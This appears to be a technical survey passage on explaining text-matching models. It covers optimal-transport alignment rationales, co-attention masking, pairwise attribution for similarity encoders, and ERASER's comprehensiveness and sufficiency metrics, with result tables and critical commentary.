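| Attention | 23 | 88.0 | 637 | 96.3 |
| Attention, *T* = 0.01 | 8 | 83.5 | 594 | 97.0 |
| Sparse attention (sparsemax) | 19 | 88.3 | 330 | 97.1 |

With two pairs of sentences, exact-*k* ranks forum posts almost as well as attention does with 23. On news articles, it uses six pairs, compared with 330 for sparse attention, and scores half a point lower. The gap is somewhat larger on other measures. On MultiNews, for instance, mean average precision is 96.3 for exact-*k* and 97.7 for sparse attention.

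On StackExchange, exact-2 keeps the fewest pairs and is the most accurate form of transport. Plain transport must pair every sentence, including thanks and details of the writer's computer, and the cost of these pairs becomes part of the score, whereas exact-2 can leave such sentences out. On MultiNews, plain transport has the highest P@1 of all the methods, perhaps because most sentences in one report of an event have a counterpart in another. The relaxed variant is the least accurate form of transport on both datasets. On MultiNews it keeps 19 pairs, as many as the strict one-to-one version, so allowing it to leave sentences unpaired made almost no difference to the number of pairs.

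The pair counts for ordinary attention look worse than they should because the threshold for an active pair is very low, about 0.00001 for two articles of 31 sentences. Many of the 637 pairs may therefore have negligible weight. The 330 pairs of sparse attention are a better comparison, because sparsemax sets unimportant weights to exactly zero. Exact-*k* still uses fewer than a fiftieth as many pairs as sparse attention.

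### Entailment and reading comprehension

On e-SNLI, the spans are single words from the premise and the hypothesis. The table shows accuracy when the model may use only active pairs. For attention, the number in brackets is the accuracy with all weights. The overlap with human highlights is an F1 score out of 100.

| Method | Accuracy | Words in active pairs | Overlap: both | Overlap: premise | Overlap: hypothesis |
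|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed one-to-one | 82.4 | 69.1% | 34.6 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| Exact-4 | 81.4 | 38.7% | 35.4 | 24.3 | 45.0 |
| Exact-3 | 81.3 | 29.6% | 39.8 | 28.6 | 50.0 |
| Exact-2 | 81.3 | 21.6% | 27.8 | 24.8 | 30.6 |
| Attention | 76.3 (82.1) | 37.9% | 32.2 | 26.6 | 37.6 |
| Attention, *T* = 0.1 | 73.9 (81.5) | 33.0% | 36.5 | 28.4 | 44.1 |
| Sparse attention | 63.5 (75.0) | 12.5% | 17.2 | 8.8 | 24.5 |

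Attention loses about six points of accuracy when it can use only its active pairs. Exact-3 comes within a point of attention's full accuracy while using fewer than a third of the words. Swanson and colleagues take this as evidence that their models depend on the alignment, while attention models do not.

The comparison supports this only in part. The transport models were trained with sparse alignments, whereas the attention models were trained with all their weights and lost some only for the test. Any model would probably do worse on input that differs so much from its training data. The attention figures are also inconsistent with the stated threshold of 0.01/(*n* × *m*). Each word distributes a fixed total of attention over the other sentence, so its largest weight always exceeds this threshold, and every word that distributes attention should have an active partner. Yet only 12.5% of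 the words count as active for sparse attention. The threshold used for the attention models was evidently higher, which removed more of the weights they normally use.

The relaxed variant again excludes few of the words that a one-to-one alignment could cover. For a premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8, a complete one-to-one alignment would cover 16 of the 22 words, or 73%. The relaxed variant covers 69.1% on average.

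The overlap with human highlights depends heavily on *k*. With two, three and four pairs, accuracy barely changes, but the overlap is 27.8, 39.8 and 35.4. Only exact-3 beats attention with a temperature of 0.1. Swanson and colleagues chose *k* for each dataset by looking at alignments on validation texts. They note that performance is robust to this choice, which is true of accuracy on e-SNLI. But choosing the *k* whose alignments look best favors plausibility, which is what the overlap score measures. The models learned their alignments without human highlights, but the reported overlap scores depend partly on them, because the threshold that turns alignments into highlights was chosen by its F1 score on validation texts with human highlights.

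On MultiRC, one input is the question with a candidate answer and the other is the passage. Each span is a sentence. Swanson and colleagues ran this task with a pretrained transformer (RoBERTa) and with a smaller recurrent encoder.

| Method | RoBERTa: task F1 | RoBERTa: overlap | Recurrent: task F1 | Recurrent: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 62.3 | 33.7 | 59.5 | 24.2 |
| Relaxed one-to-two | 62.2 | 35.9 | 60.2 | 29.1 |
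| Exact-2 | 62.5 | 34.7 | 61.0 | 22.7 |
| Exact-3 | 62.0 | 37.3 | – | – |
| Attention | 62.6 | 21.3 | 61.4 | 15.7 |
| Sparse attention | 59.3 | 21.2 | 60.7 | 25.0 |

With RoBERTa, every form of transport agrees much better with the human evidence than attention does, at nearly the same task score. Exact-3 has the best overlap, 37.3, compared with 21.3 for attention. With the recurrent encoder, relaxed one-to-two still has the highest overlap, but sparse attention scores higher than one-to-one and exact-2. The choice of encoder affects the overlap about as much as the choice between transport and attention.

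The transport models score lower on the task than some of the ERASER models, whose scores Swanson and colleagues reprint. On e-SNLI, the design of Lei and colleagues has a task F1 of 90.3, about nine points above the exact-*k* models, and its overlap of 37.9 is close to the 39.8 of exact-3. Part of the F1 gap may come from the encoder, since the transport models used recurrent networks on e-SNLI instead of a pretrained transformer. On MultiRC, where they used RoBERTa, the gap is only about two points. Sparse alignments therefore preserve accuracy compared with attention models that use the same encoder, but not compared with every model that gives rationales.

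Human highlights can also serve as training data, in which case they account for 80% of the loss and the labels for 20%. Exact-2 then reaches an overlap of 51.3 on MultiRC, compared with 45.6 for Lei and colleagues' design with the same kind of supervision, but its task F1 is lower (61.0 against 65.5).

### Human ratings of the alignments

Forum posts have no human highlights, so Swanson and colleagues asked eight people to rate 270 alignments from StackExchange. The alignments came from exact-2, attention with a temperature of 0.01 and sparse attention. For each pair of similar posts, the annotators gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for low redundancy, relevance and overall quality. The attention models produced many more aligned pairs than the annotators saw, because they were shown only the two or three with the highest weights.

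Attention did better on relevance, while exact-2 did better on overall quality and much better on redundancy. Swanson and colleagues explain that attention did better on relevance because repeating a safe choice leads to fewer mistakes. If a title is clearly relevant, pairing it with three sentences gives three acceptable pairs, but they tell the reader little more than one pair would.

Part of Exact-2's advantage comes from the way it is built, which prevents any sentence from appearing in two pairs. This helps readers, but a simple rule could do the same for attention, such as skipping any pair that reuses a sentence. The study did not include such a baseline. Annotators rated whether the pairs looked sensible, so their scores are evidence of plausibility and do not show whether the ranking depended on those pairs.

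### How faithful the alignments are

Swanson and colleagues call their alignments faithful for two reasons. The prediction uses only the selected spans, and it is easy to attribute to those spans because the model computes it from the alignment with either a linear function or a shallow network. The first reason is the usual argument for select-then-predict models, and the second is stronger for ranking than for classification.

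In ranking, the score is a sum with one term for each aligned pair. If exact-2 aligns two posts with costs of 0.12 and 0.30, the second pair contributes 71% of the total. A high cost means a poor match, so the second pair is weaker evidence that the posts are similar. Comparing costs also explains why one post ranks above another. A competitor with costs of 0.25 and 0.45 would rank lower because both of its pairs are further apart, provided that the two ranked posts are equally long.

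This design also leaves little room for the codes that a selector and a predictor can develop. No separate predictor interprets the choice of pairs, so choosing the first sentence instead of the last conveys nothing beyond the cost of the pair. The model encodes each sentence independently, so an aligned sentence's vector contains nothing about its neighbours. If we delete all the unaligned sentences and run exact-*k* again, it must return the same pairs, because the set with the lowest total cost is still available and there are only fewer alternatives. Few of the other methods have such a strong form of sufficiency.

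The dummy points create one exception. In exact-*k*, each pair has a mass of 1/(*n* + *m* − *k*), so the score depends on the number of sentences as well as on the aligned ones. If two posts have four sentences each and two aligned pairs with costs of 0.12 and 0.30, the score is 0.42/6 = 0.07. With the same two pairs but ten sentences in the second post, the score is 0.42/12 = 0.035, which looks like a much better match. Unless the program corrects for this, longer candidates have an advantage that the alignment does not show.

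The alignment also does not explain the costs. It shows which sentences the model compared, but a neural encoder computed the distance of 0.12 between them, and that distance might reflect a shared product name rather than the problem the writers describe. The aligned pairs may not be necessary for the result either. If two articles have ten equally close pairs of sentences, exact-6 shows six of them, and deleting those six would leave four that are just as close.

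The output of the classification models does not divide into a share for each pair, because the small network mixes the averaged vectors in a nonlinear way. On e-SNLI, the recurrent encoder also reads the whole sentence, so a selected word's vector can carry information from unselected words, as in the transformer leak described earlier. A model could therefore align "man" with "person" and still detect a contradiction elsewhere in the two sentences. The accuracy of 81.3% from three pairs of words does not rule this out, because the encoder computes the vectors from complete sentences. Testing for it would require encoding the selected words on their own and measuring the accuracy again.

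On MultiRC, the model encodes each sentence separately, so a sentence's vector contains no information from the other sentences. The choice of sentences still depends on the whole passage, and the network that follows is as hard to interpret as on e-SNLI.

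## Other ways to explain a match by pairs of words

Swanson and colleagues have to train a new model to get their alignments. Other methods explain an existing model, learn the alignment from human labels, or change the transport problem so that words can stay unmatched.

| Approach | What it takes in | What it returns | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking co-attention | A trained entailment model | A few pairs of words or phrases | Whether the output stays the same with only these pairs |
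| Inverse transport | Experts' sentence alignments and other labels | Aligned and misaligned sentences, plus a decision | Accuracy with and without the selected sentences |
| Partial and unbalanced transport | Word vectors for two sentences | Word pairs and unmatched words | Agreement with human alignments |
| Second-order attribution | A trained encoder and two texts | A positive or negative contribution for every pair | Whether contributions add up to the score; models with known pairs |

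### Masking the attention between two sentences

Many models for natural language inference, the task in e-SNLI, compare the premise and the hypothesis through co-attention. They compute a weight for every pair of words and give each word a weighted average of the other sentence's word vectors. *Alignment Rationale for Natural Language Inference* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents AREC, a method that puts a mask on these weights after training. A zero in the mask cuts the link between two words but leaves both words in the text.

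For each sentence pair, AREC searches for the mask that minimises λ₀*L*₀ + λ₁*L*₁ + λ₂*L*₂:

- *L*₀ is the distance between the model's class scores with and without the mask. Jiang and colleagues require similar scores, not just the same label, because many different masks can preserve a label.
- *L*₁ counts the pairs that remain, so the alignment should be short.
- *L*₂ counts the two-by-two blocks of the mask that contain exactly three ones. Such blocks occur where the selected pairs do not form a rectangle, and a rectangle means that one whole phrase is paired with another.

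The search uses random masks whose values can be exactly zero or one, much as HardKuma does. The weight λ₀ is 1, and the other two weights are 0.15 times the share of sampled masks that preserve the label. Brevity therefore has little weight when few sampled masks preserve the label.

In one example, the premise is "Passengers in a rusty yellow car driving down the street" and the hypothesis is "People walk through a store". AREC keeps three links: "passengers" with "people", "car driving" with "walk through", and "street" with "store".

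The table shows results for BERT on SNLI. The first column is the total change in the class scores as growing shares of the highest-ranked links are kept. DiffMask, a competing method, learns from a training set how to choose masks.

| Method | Change over growing shares (lower is better) | Change with final alignment (lower is better) | Links kept | Readability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-attention weights | 0.52 | 0.45 | 27.91% | 2.19 |
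| LIME | 0.82 | 0.44 | 39.69% | 2.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.45 | 0.42 | 59.82% | 2.28 |
| DiffMask | 0.62 | 1.00 | 14.40% | 3.08 |
| AREC | 0.43 | 0.36 | 6.05% | 3.98 |

For the first three methods, Jiang and colleagues added links until the scores were about as close to the original as AREC's, so the number of links is the fairer comparison. They admit that AREC directly optimises several of the measures it does well on. The readability ratings, from two annotators and 300 examples, don't have this problem, but they measure plausibility. On ESIM, a recurrent model, the plain co-attention weights beat AREC in the first column (0.24 against 0.40). Attention may therefore explain models that compare two texts better than it explains the single-text classifiers at the centre of the attention dispute.

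The test also supports a narrower claim than an ordinary rationale does, because the model still reads every word. In BERT, the mask applies only to attention between premise words and hypothesis words. The classification and separator tokens can still attend to both sentences, so information can pass between the sentences through these tokens without appearing in the alignment.

Jiang and colleagues also used AREC to find a fault in the models. On HANS, the models tended to link identical words, so they wrongly predicted that "The president advised the doctor" entails "The doctor advised the president". A separate program then identified who did what to whom, and a new mask allowed links only between identical predicates and between phrases with the same role. On non-entailment cases of this kind, BERT's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 96.3% and ESIM's from 0.2% to 99.1%. Jiang and colleagues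 take this as further evidence that AREC is faithful. The result shows that changing the links changes the decision, but the successful mask came from the other program. When the roles are swapped, that mask removes most of the links, and a model might predict non-entailment only because so few are left.

### Learning the costs from labelled alignments

Ordinary transport starts from costs and computes the cheapest plan. Inverse transport starts from a plan that people provide and looks for costs that would lead to it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction*, apply this to Chinese legal cases. Their model, IOT-Match, chooses the costs *C* that minimise

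KL(*Â* ‖ *A*\*(*C*))

Here *Â* is the experts' alignment, *A*\*(*C*) is the plan that Sinkhorn's algorithm computes from the costs, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Suppose two cases have two sentences each, and the experts pair the first sentence of one case with the first of the other, and the second with the second. With equal costs, every pair has a mass of 0.25. If the entropy weight ε is 0.1 and training lowers the cost of each labelled pair by 0.2, the mass of each labelled pair rises to 0.44 and the mass of each other pair falls to 0.06.

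A neural network computes the costs, so the model can also align new cases. Each cost depends on how different two sentences are in meaning, and it is lower if the network assigns them the same legal role (a key circumstance, a constitutive element of the crime or a focus of the dispute). Pairs above a threshold count as aligned. A language model then writes one explanation for each possible verdict (match, partial match or mismatch), and a classifier chooses the verdict based on the selected sentences and these explanations.

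This takes a lot of supervision. For the ELAM dataset, legal experts labelled 5,000 pairs of cases with sentence roles, alignments, verdicts and written explanations. A second dataset, eCAIL, has labels derived automatically from existing tags. On ELAM, IOT-Match still extracted rationales with competitive accuracy when trained with only 10% to 20% of the alignment labels, but this experiment did not reduce the number of role labels.

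IOT-Match predicted 73.9% of the verdicts correctly on ELAM, compared with 71.9% for the best earlier method, and 82.0% on eCAIL, compared with 73.3%. Its rationale extraction accuracy on ELAM was 86.8%, while a version with ordinary transport reached 83.1%. To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues varied the input to the final classifier:

| Input | ELAM accuracy | eCAIL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 68.83% | 71.33% |
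| Selected sentences | 70.35% | 72.67% |
| All other sentences | 65.01% | 72.40% |
| Selected sentences and explanations | 73.87% | 82.00% |
| All other sentences and explanations | 69.98% | 79.20% |

They conclude that accuracy drops dramatically without the selected sentences. On ELAM it drops by about five points, but on eCAIL, without the explanations, it drops by 0.27 points, or two of the 750 test cases. The rows with explanations are harder to interpret because the language model writes the explanations from the selected sentences, so removing those sentences doesn't remove all of their content.

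The scores for all sentences are also identical to those of the Sentence-BERT baseline, which suggests that Yu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of input. If so, the test measures how much information the sentences contain, not which sentences one classifier relied on. The test also doesn't evaluate the pairing, because the final classifier, as they describe it, receives the selected sentences but not the alignment matrix. The pairs can therefore affect the prediction only through the written explanations.

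### Letting words stay unmatched

IOT-Match uses balanced transport, in which every sentence must send or receive its full share of mass. In one example from the paper, the cases have 16 and 8 sentences but only two aligned pairs, so no balanced plan could reproduce the experts' alignment. Dummy points solve this by absorbing the extra mass. Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023), who align words between two sentences in the same language in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*, instead relax the requirement that all mass must move.

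Partial transport moves only a fixed fraction of the total mass, and no word can send or receive more than its own mass. In the earlier example with two spans on one side and three on the other, moving two thirds of the mass pairs *x*₁ with *y*₁ and *x*₂ with *y*₂ and leaves *y*₃ unpaired. Exact-*k* is the special case in which every span has a mass of one and the plan moves *k* units.

Unbalanced transport has no fixed total. Words can send or receive more or less than their share, but the plan pays a penalty, with weight τ, for the deviation. For two texts of one word each, both with a mass of one, the best plan without the entropy term moves

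exp(−*c*/2τ)

where *c* is the cost of the pair. With τ at 0.2, a close pair with a cost of 0.1 gets a mass of 0.78, and a distant pair with a cost of 0.9 gets 0.11. Poor matches therefore fade gradually, whereas exact-*k* must choose *k* pairs even if all of them are poor. Arase and colleagues give up part of this advantage, because they rescale each finished plan so that its largest entry is one. Even two unrelated sentences will then normally keep at least one pair above the threshold.

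The table shows F1 scores on four of their six datasets for methods trained without human alignments. The score counts words correctly left unmatched as well as correct pairs.

| Dataset | Unmatched words | Balanced, exact | Balanced, entropy and threshold | Partial, entropy and threshold | Unbalanced, entropy and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-RTE | 63.8% | 20.6 | 88.8 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
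| Newsela | 33.3% | 41.4 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Edinburgh++ | 27.4% | 49.0 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| Wiki | 8.3% | 66.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.8 |

Partial transport helps most when many words have no counterpart. But adding entropy and a threshold to balanced transport raises the scores far more than switching to another form of transport does. Arase and colleagues tuned that threshold on human alignments. The scores measure only plausibility, because the experiment has no classifier whose decision the alignment could explain.

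*Graph Optimal Transport for Cross-Domain Alignment* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2020) adds optimal transport to the training of existing networks, and matches relations between words as well as the words themselves. The paper reports better results on tasks such as translation and summarisation, but these don't show that the network's output depends on the alignment.

### Splitting a similarity score into pairs

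Many search systems turn each text into one vector and score two texts by the dot product of their vectors, without computing an alignment. If each text's vector is the sum of its word vectors, the score nevertheless splits into pairs:

(*u*₁ + *u*₂) · (*v*₁ + *v*₂) = *u*₁·*v*₁ + *u*₁·*v*₂ + *u*₂·*v*₁ + *u*₂·*v*₂

Let *u*₁ and *v*₁ be (1, 0), and let *u*₂ and *v*₂ be (0, 1). The score is 2, with 1 from *u*₁–*v*₁ and 1 from *u*₂–*v*₂. If we swap *v*₁ and *v*₂, the score is still 2, but it comes from *u*₁–*v*₂ and *u*₂–*v*₁. A single-word score adds up the scores of all the pairs that include the word, so every word scores 1 in both cases, and we can't tell which words matched. For the same reason, single-word explanations of search results, such as those in *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025), can show that a word raised a document's rank but not what it matched.

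In a transformer, the final word vectors also contain information from the surrounding words, so multiplying them doesn't give the contribution of the original words. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) therefore trace the score back to earlier layers. They extend integrated gradients, with padding as the neutral input, to split the text's vector into one part *u*ᵢ for each token. They split the other text's vector into parts *v*ⱼ in the same way, and the contribution of each pair is *u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ.

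The contributions add up to the score if padding has a zero vector and the score is a plain dot product. Möller and colleagues had to modify and retrain their encoders to meet these conditions, which lowered the best model's correlation with human similarity ratings from 87.6 to 85.9. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a later approximation that works with unmodified encoders.

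With 50 steps from padding to the text, the contributions at the ninth layer added up to within about 0.005 of the score. At the input layer of the same model, the error had not started to converge after 2,500 steps. The strongest 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. The standard deviation fell below 5% only when at least 78% of the pairs were included. A short alignment extracted from such an encoder could therefore be a very inaccurate explanation of the score.

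Möller and colleagues call their attributions provably correct because they add up to the score, but a correct total does not show that each pair has the right value. In the two-word example, the contributions add up to 2 with either pairing. In their own results, 95% of the contributions were positive at the output layer, while 38% were negative at layer 11, even though both sets explain the same scores.

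*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) uses BiLRP, which splits the two vectors differently. It passes each number in a text's vector back through the network, and each layer divides that number among the units in proportion to their contributions. This requires no retraining, but it takes two backward passes per dimension, or 1,536 for vectors of 768 numbers.

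Some encoders don't need this splitting at the level of their output vectors. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) studies one such design, late interaction, which matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and adds up the similarities. These matches break down the score exactly, although several tokens can be matched to the same one and each token's vector still depends on its context.

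### Testing a single pair

Deleting a word removes all of its pairs at once. In the two-word example, deleting the first word of either text lowers the score from 2 to 1, whichever words match. To isolate the pair *u*₁–*v*₁, we need four scores:

score of the full texts − score without *u*₁ − score without *v*₁ + score without both

With the original pairing, this gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and after the swap it gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For sums of fixed word vectors, the result is exactly *u*₁·*v*₁. In a transformer, deleting a word also changes the other words' vectors, so the result depends on which other words are present.

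Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, use many masked copies instead of four. They fit a formula to the model's scores on these copies, with one term for each token and one for each pair of tokens. They measure faithfulness by the squared error of the fit. Each token stays in a copy with probability *p*, and a high *p* keeps the copies closer to normal inputs. Because the encoders process images and captions separately, 100 masked images and 100 masked captions give 10,000 scores. They also extend deletion metrics to pairs and report that explanations with pairs outperform single-token ones. Their experiments match images with captions, but the formula would also work for two texts.

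AREC's mask is another direct test, since it removes the link between two words without deleting either one. It requires attention between the two texts, so it can't be used on an encoder that processes them separately.

Explanations can also be checked on a model whose relevant pairs are already known. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) uses a hand-written model that counts matches between two sequences of six digits, and BiLRP recovers the true pairs better than the baselines. Vasileiou and Eberle trained BERT to count matching nouns in two sentences. The average cosine similarity between BiLRP's matrix and the true pairs was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for products of word vectors and 0.62 for a method based on second derivatives. BERT's counts correlated at 0.89 with the correct counts on test sentences, so it probably used the noun pairs, though this is less certain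 than for the hand-written model. For ordinary similarity models, Vasileiou and Eberle tested only the ranking of single tokens, after adding up the scores of each token's pairs.

In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) had annotators link phrases in 7,071 examples from SNLI and FEVER. For instance, "women" in "Two women are running" is linked to "men" in "Two men are walking". The test deletes linked phrases and measures the loss of confidence per deleted token. A baseline keeps one phrase from each link and replaces its partner with a random phrase from the other text. With the shortest phrases, the most relevant human links caused a larger loss than this baseline for every label except entailment on SNLI. With longer phrases on FEVER, the baselines mostly caused the larger loss.

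The replacement test shows that the partner matters, but not that the model compares the two phrases. If "women" and "men" each affected the decision separately, deleting both would still beat the baseline. The four-score calculation would help distinguish separate effects from a comparison.

Finding the right words is also easier than finding the right pairs. On SNLI, Sun reports at best 57.40% agreement between explanations of BERT and human span pairs, notably lower than the agreement on single tokens. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) gives a language model three extracted pairs of claim and evidence spans, which it uses to write an explanation of its uncertainty. The paper's faithfulness scores compare the written explanations, so an individual pair could still be wrong.

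## Measuring faithfulness by deleting words

Several of the tables so far contain sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Most researchers compute these scores in the form set by ERASER, the benchmark from DeYoung and colleagues. It combines seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence:

| Dataset | Decision | Average tokens per document | Share marked in training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
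| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial report shows that a treatment raises, lowers or does not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Whether a candidate answer is true | 303 | 17.4% |
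| CoS-E | Choose the answer to a common-sense question | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | 16 | 27.3% |

In the first three datasets, the original annotators did not have to mark all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired people to mark some of the texts exhaustively. On the film reviews they used for validation, the exhaustive markings cover 19.1% of the text, compared with 7.5% for the original markings.

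ERASER measures faithfulness with two metrics based on deleting words, which require only the model and the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues offer them as a starting point and say the best way to measure faithfulness is an open question.

### The two formulas

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(rationale alone)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the class it predicted from the full text, whether or not that class is correct. The class stays fixed even if the model would predict a different one from the shortened text.

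Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.60 without the rationale and 0.80 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Because it is confusing that a sufficient rationale has a low sufficiency score, some researchers reverse the sign. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define sufficiency as

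1 − max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(rationale alone))

which gives 0.90 in the example. Higher is then better for both scores. A sufficiency of 0.9 is therefore good in their paper but would be terrible in ERASER's, so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

Either difference can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident after losing the rationale, which is unexpected if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency means the model is more confident given the rationale alone than given the whole text. Kamp and colleagues show this with a film-review sentence in which people had marked "the greatest family-oriented". The model gives the positive class a higher probability for these words than for the whole sentence, so the other words must have lowered that probability.

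ERASER treats lower sufficiency scores as better, so −0.25 beats 0. This ranking is hard to defend. If the full text gives 0.70 and the rationale alone gives 0.95, the rationale has left out whatever lowered the model's confidence, so it explains the prediction no better than a rationale that reproduces the 0.70. Carton and colleagues avoid the problem by setting negative differences to zero, which gives both rationales the same score.

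Negative values also make averages harder to interpret. Two texts with sufficiencies of −0.2 and 0.2 average to zero, the same as two texts whose rationales reproduce the prediction exactly. Kamp and colleagues scored human rationales with several models and found generally positive averages for BERT and negative ones for ModernBERT, a newer transformer. The rationales were the same, so the difference must come from how the models respond to missing context.

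### Averaging over several lengths

For methods that only score each word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring words as the rationale, up to the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. Because the result depends on a single cut-off, they also compute both faithfulness scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average each score over the five cut-offs. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

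All the rows in the table below are made up. The top 20% of the words are the rationale from the earlier example.

| Words selected | *p* without them | Comprehensiveness | *p* from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Top 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Top 10% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Top 20% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Top 50% | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
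| Average | | 0.20 | | 0.18 |

The printed formula also has a level zero and divides by one more than the number of levels. If level zero means that no words have been selected, it adds 0 to the comprehensiveness total. To the sufficiency total, it adds the drop in the class's probability when every word is deleted, which is 0.40 if the model gives the class 0.50 on an empty text. The averages would then be 0.17 for comprehensiveness and 0.21 for sufficiency. Programs that handle level zero differently will give slightly different scores for the same explanation.

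The five levels also cover different numbers of words in different datasets. In an Evidence Inference article of average length, the top 1% is 48 tokens, which is close to the number people marked, and the top 50% is about 2,400. In a pair of short sentences from e-SNLI, 1% is a fraction of a word and 5% is about one word. The average depends only on how a method ranks the words, not on the size of the gaps between their scores.

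### Correcting for what the model predicts from nothing

A model usually gives some class a substantial probability even when the text is empty. Carton and colleagues found an extreme case in a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. It predicts "no attack" when the input is empty. Annotators marked only attacks, so the rationale for a harmless comment is empty. For one such comment, the empty rationale appears almost perfectly sufficient, with a score of 0.971 in the reversed version of sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is 0.

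They correct for this with the null difference, which is the confidence the model loses when the whole text disappears:

null difference = max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(empty text))

Normalised comprehensiveness is comprehensiveness divided by the null difference. Normalised sufficiency, with the reversed sign, is

(sufficiency of the rationale − sufficiency of an empty rationale) / (1 − sufficiency of an empty rationale)

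In the worked example, the empty text gives 0.50, so the null difference is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The reversed sufficiency is 0.90 for the rationale and 0.60 for an empty rationale, so normalised sufficiency is (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75. The rationale alone preserves three quarters of the confidence that the text adds, and deleting the rationale removes three quarters of it. Carton and colleagues limit both scores to the range from 0 to 1.

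For the harmless comment, normalised sufficiency falls from 0.971 to 0, as it should. On FEVER, human rationales for "refutes" had higher comprehensiveness than those for "supports". The correction largely removed this gap, so it was probably due to the model's default prediction and not to the rationales. On Movie Reviews and MultiRC, similar gaps between the classes remained.

The correction is unreliable when the null difference is small. For the harmless comment it is 0.029, so a change of 0.01 in the model's output would shift a normalised score by about a third of its range. If the model is at least as confident on the empty text as on the full one, the formulas divide by zero.

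### ERASER's results for scoring methods

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, simple gradients and LIME as ways of scoring words. As a baseline, they also scored words at random and averaged the results of ten runs. Within each dataset, all three methods explain the same model, so differences between them do not come from the classifier. Each cell shows comprehensiveness followed by sufficiency, both averaged over the deletion levels and with ERASER's original sign.

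| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
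| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME scores best on both measures on every dataset except Evidence Inference. Part of its lead may be because it fits its word scores to the model's output on copies of the text with words removed, and the test also removes words.

Attention does poorly, with comprehensiveness clearly above the random level only on Movie Reviews. On e-SNLI, the words with the highest attention weights support the prediction less well than random words do (0.583 against 0.487). A comprehensiveness of 0.105 might seem modestly successful if it weren't compared with the random level.

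On BoolQ, attention agrees best with the human markings. DeYoung and colleagues measure this agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which approaches 1 when the marked words get the highest scores. Attention reaches 0.525, while gradients, LIME and random scores are all between 0.072 and 0.074. Yet deleting the words attention ranks highest lowers the model's confidence by only 0.010 on average, which suggests that attention's explanations here are plausible but unfaithful.

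The BoolQ result is weaker evidence than it seems, because no method has a comprehensiveness above 0.028 on that dataset. The articles were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used a recurrent network with simpler word vectors, which had an F1 score of only 0.471 on these yes/no questions. If a model has learned little from the text, deleting any part of the text will make little difference, so the test cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The e-SNLI result is more informative because that model has an F1 score of 0.960 and its confidence changes a lot when words are deleted.

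### Why ERASER exempts select-then-predict models

DeYoung and colleagues consider select-then-predict models faithful by construction, so they report no deletion scores for these models and measure only their overlap with human markings. Even the collapsed runs, which have zero overlap, therefore count as faithful.

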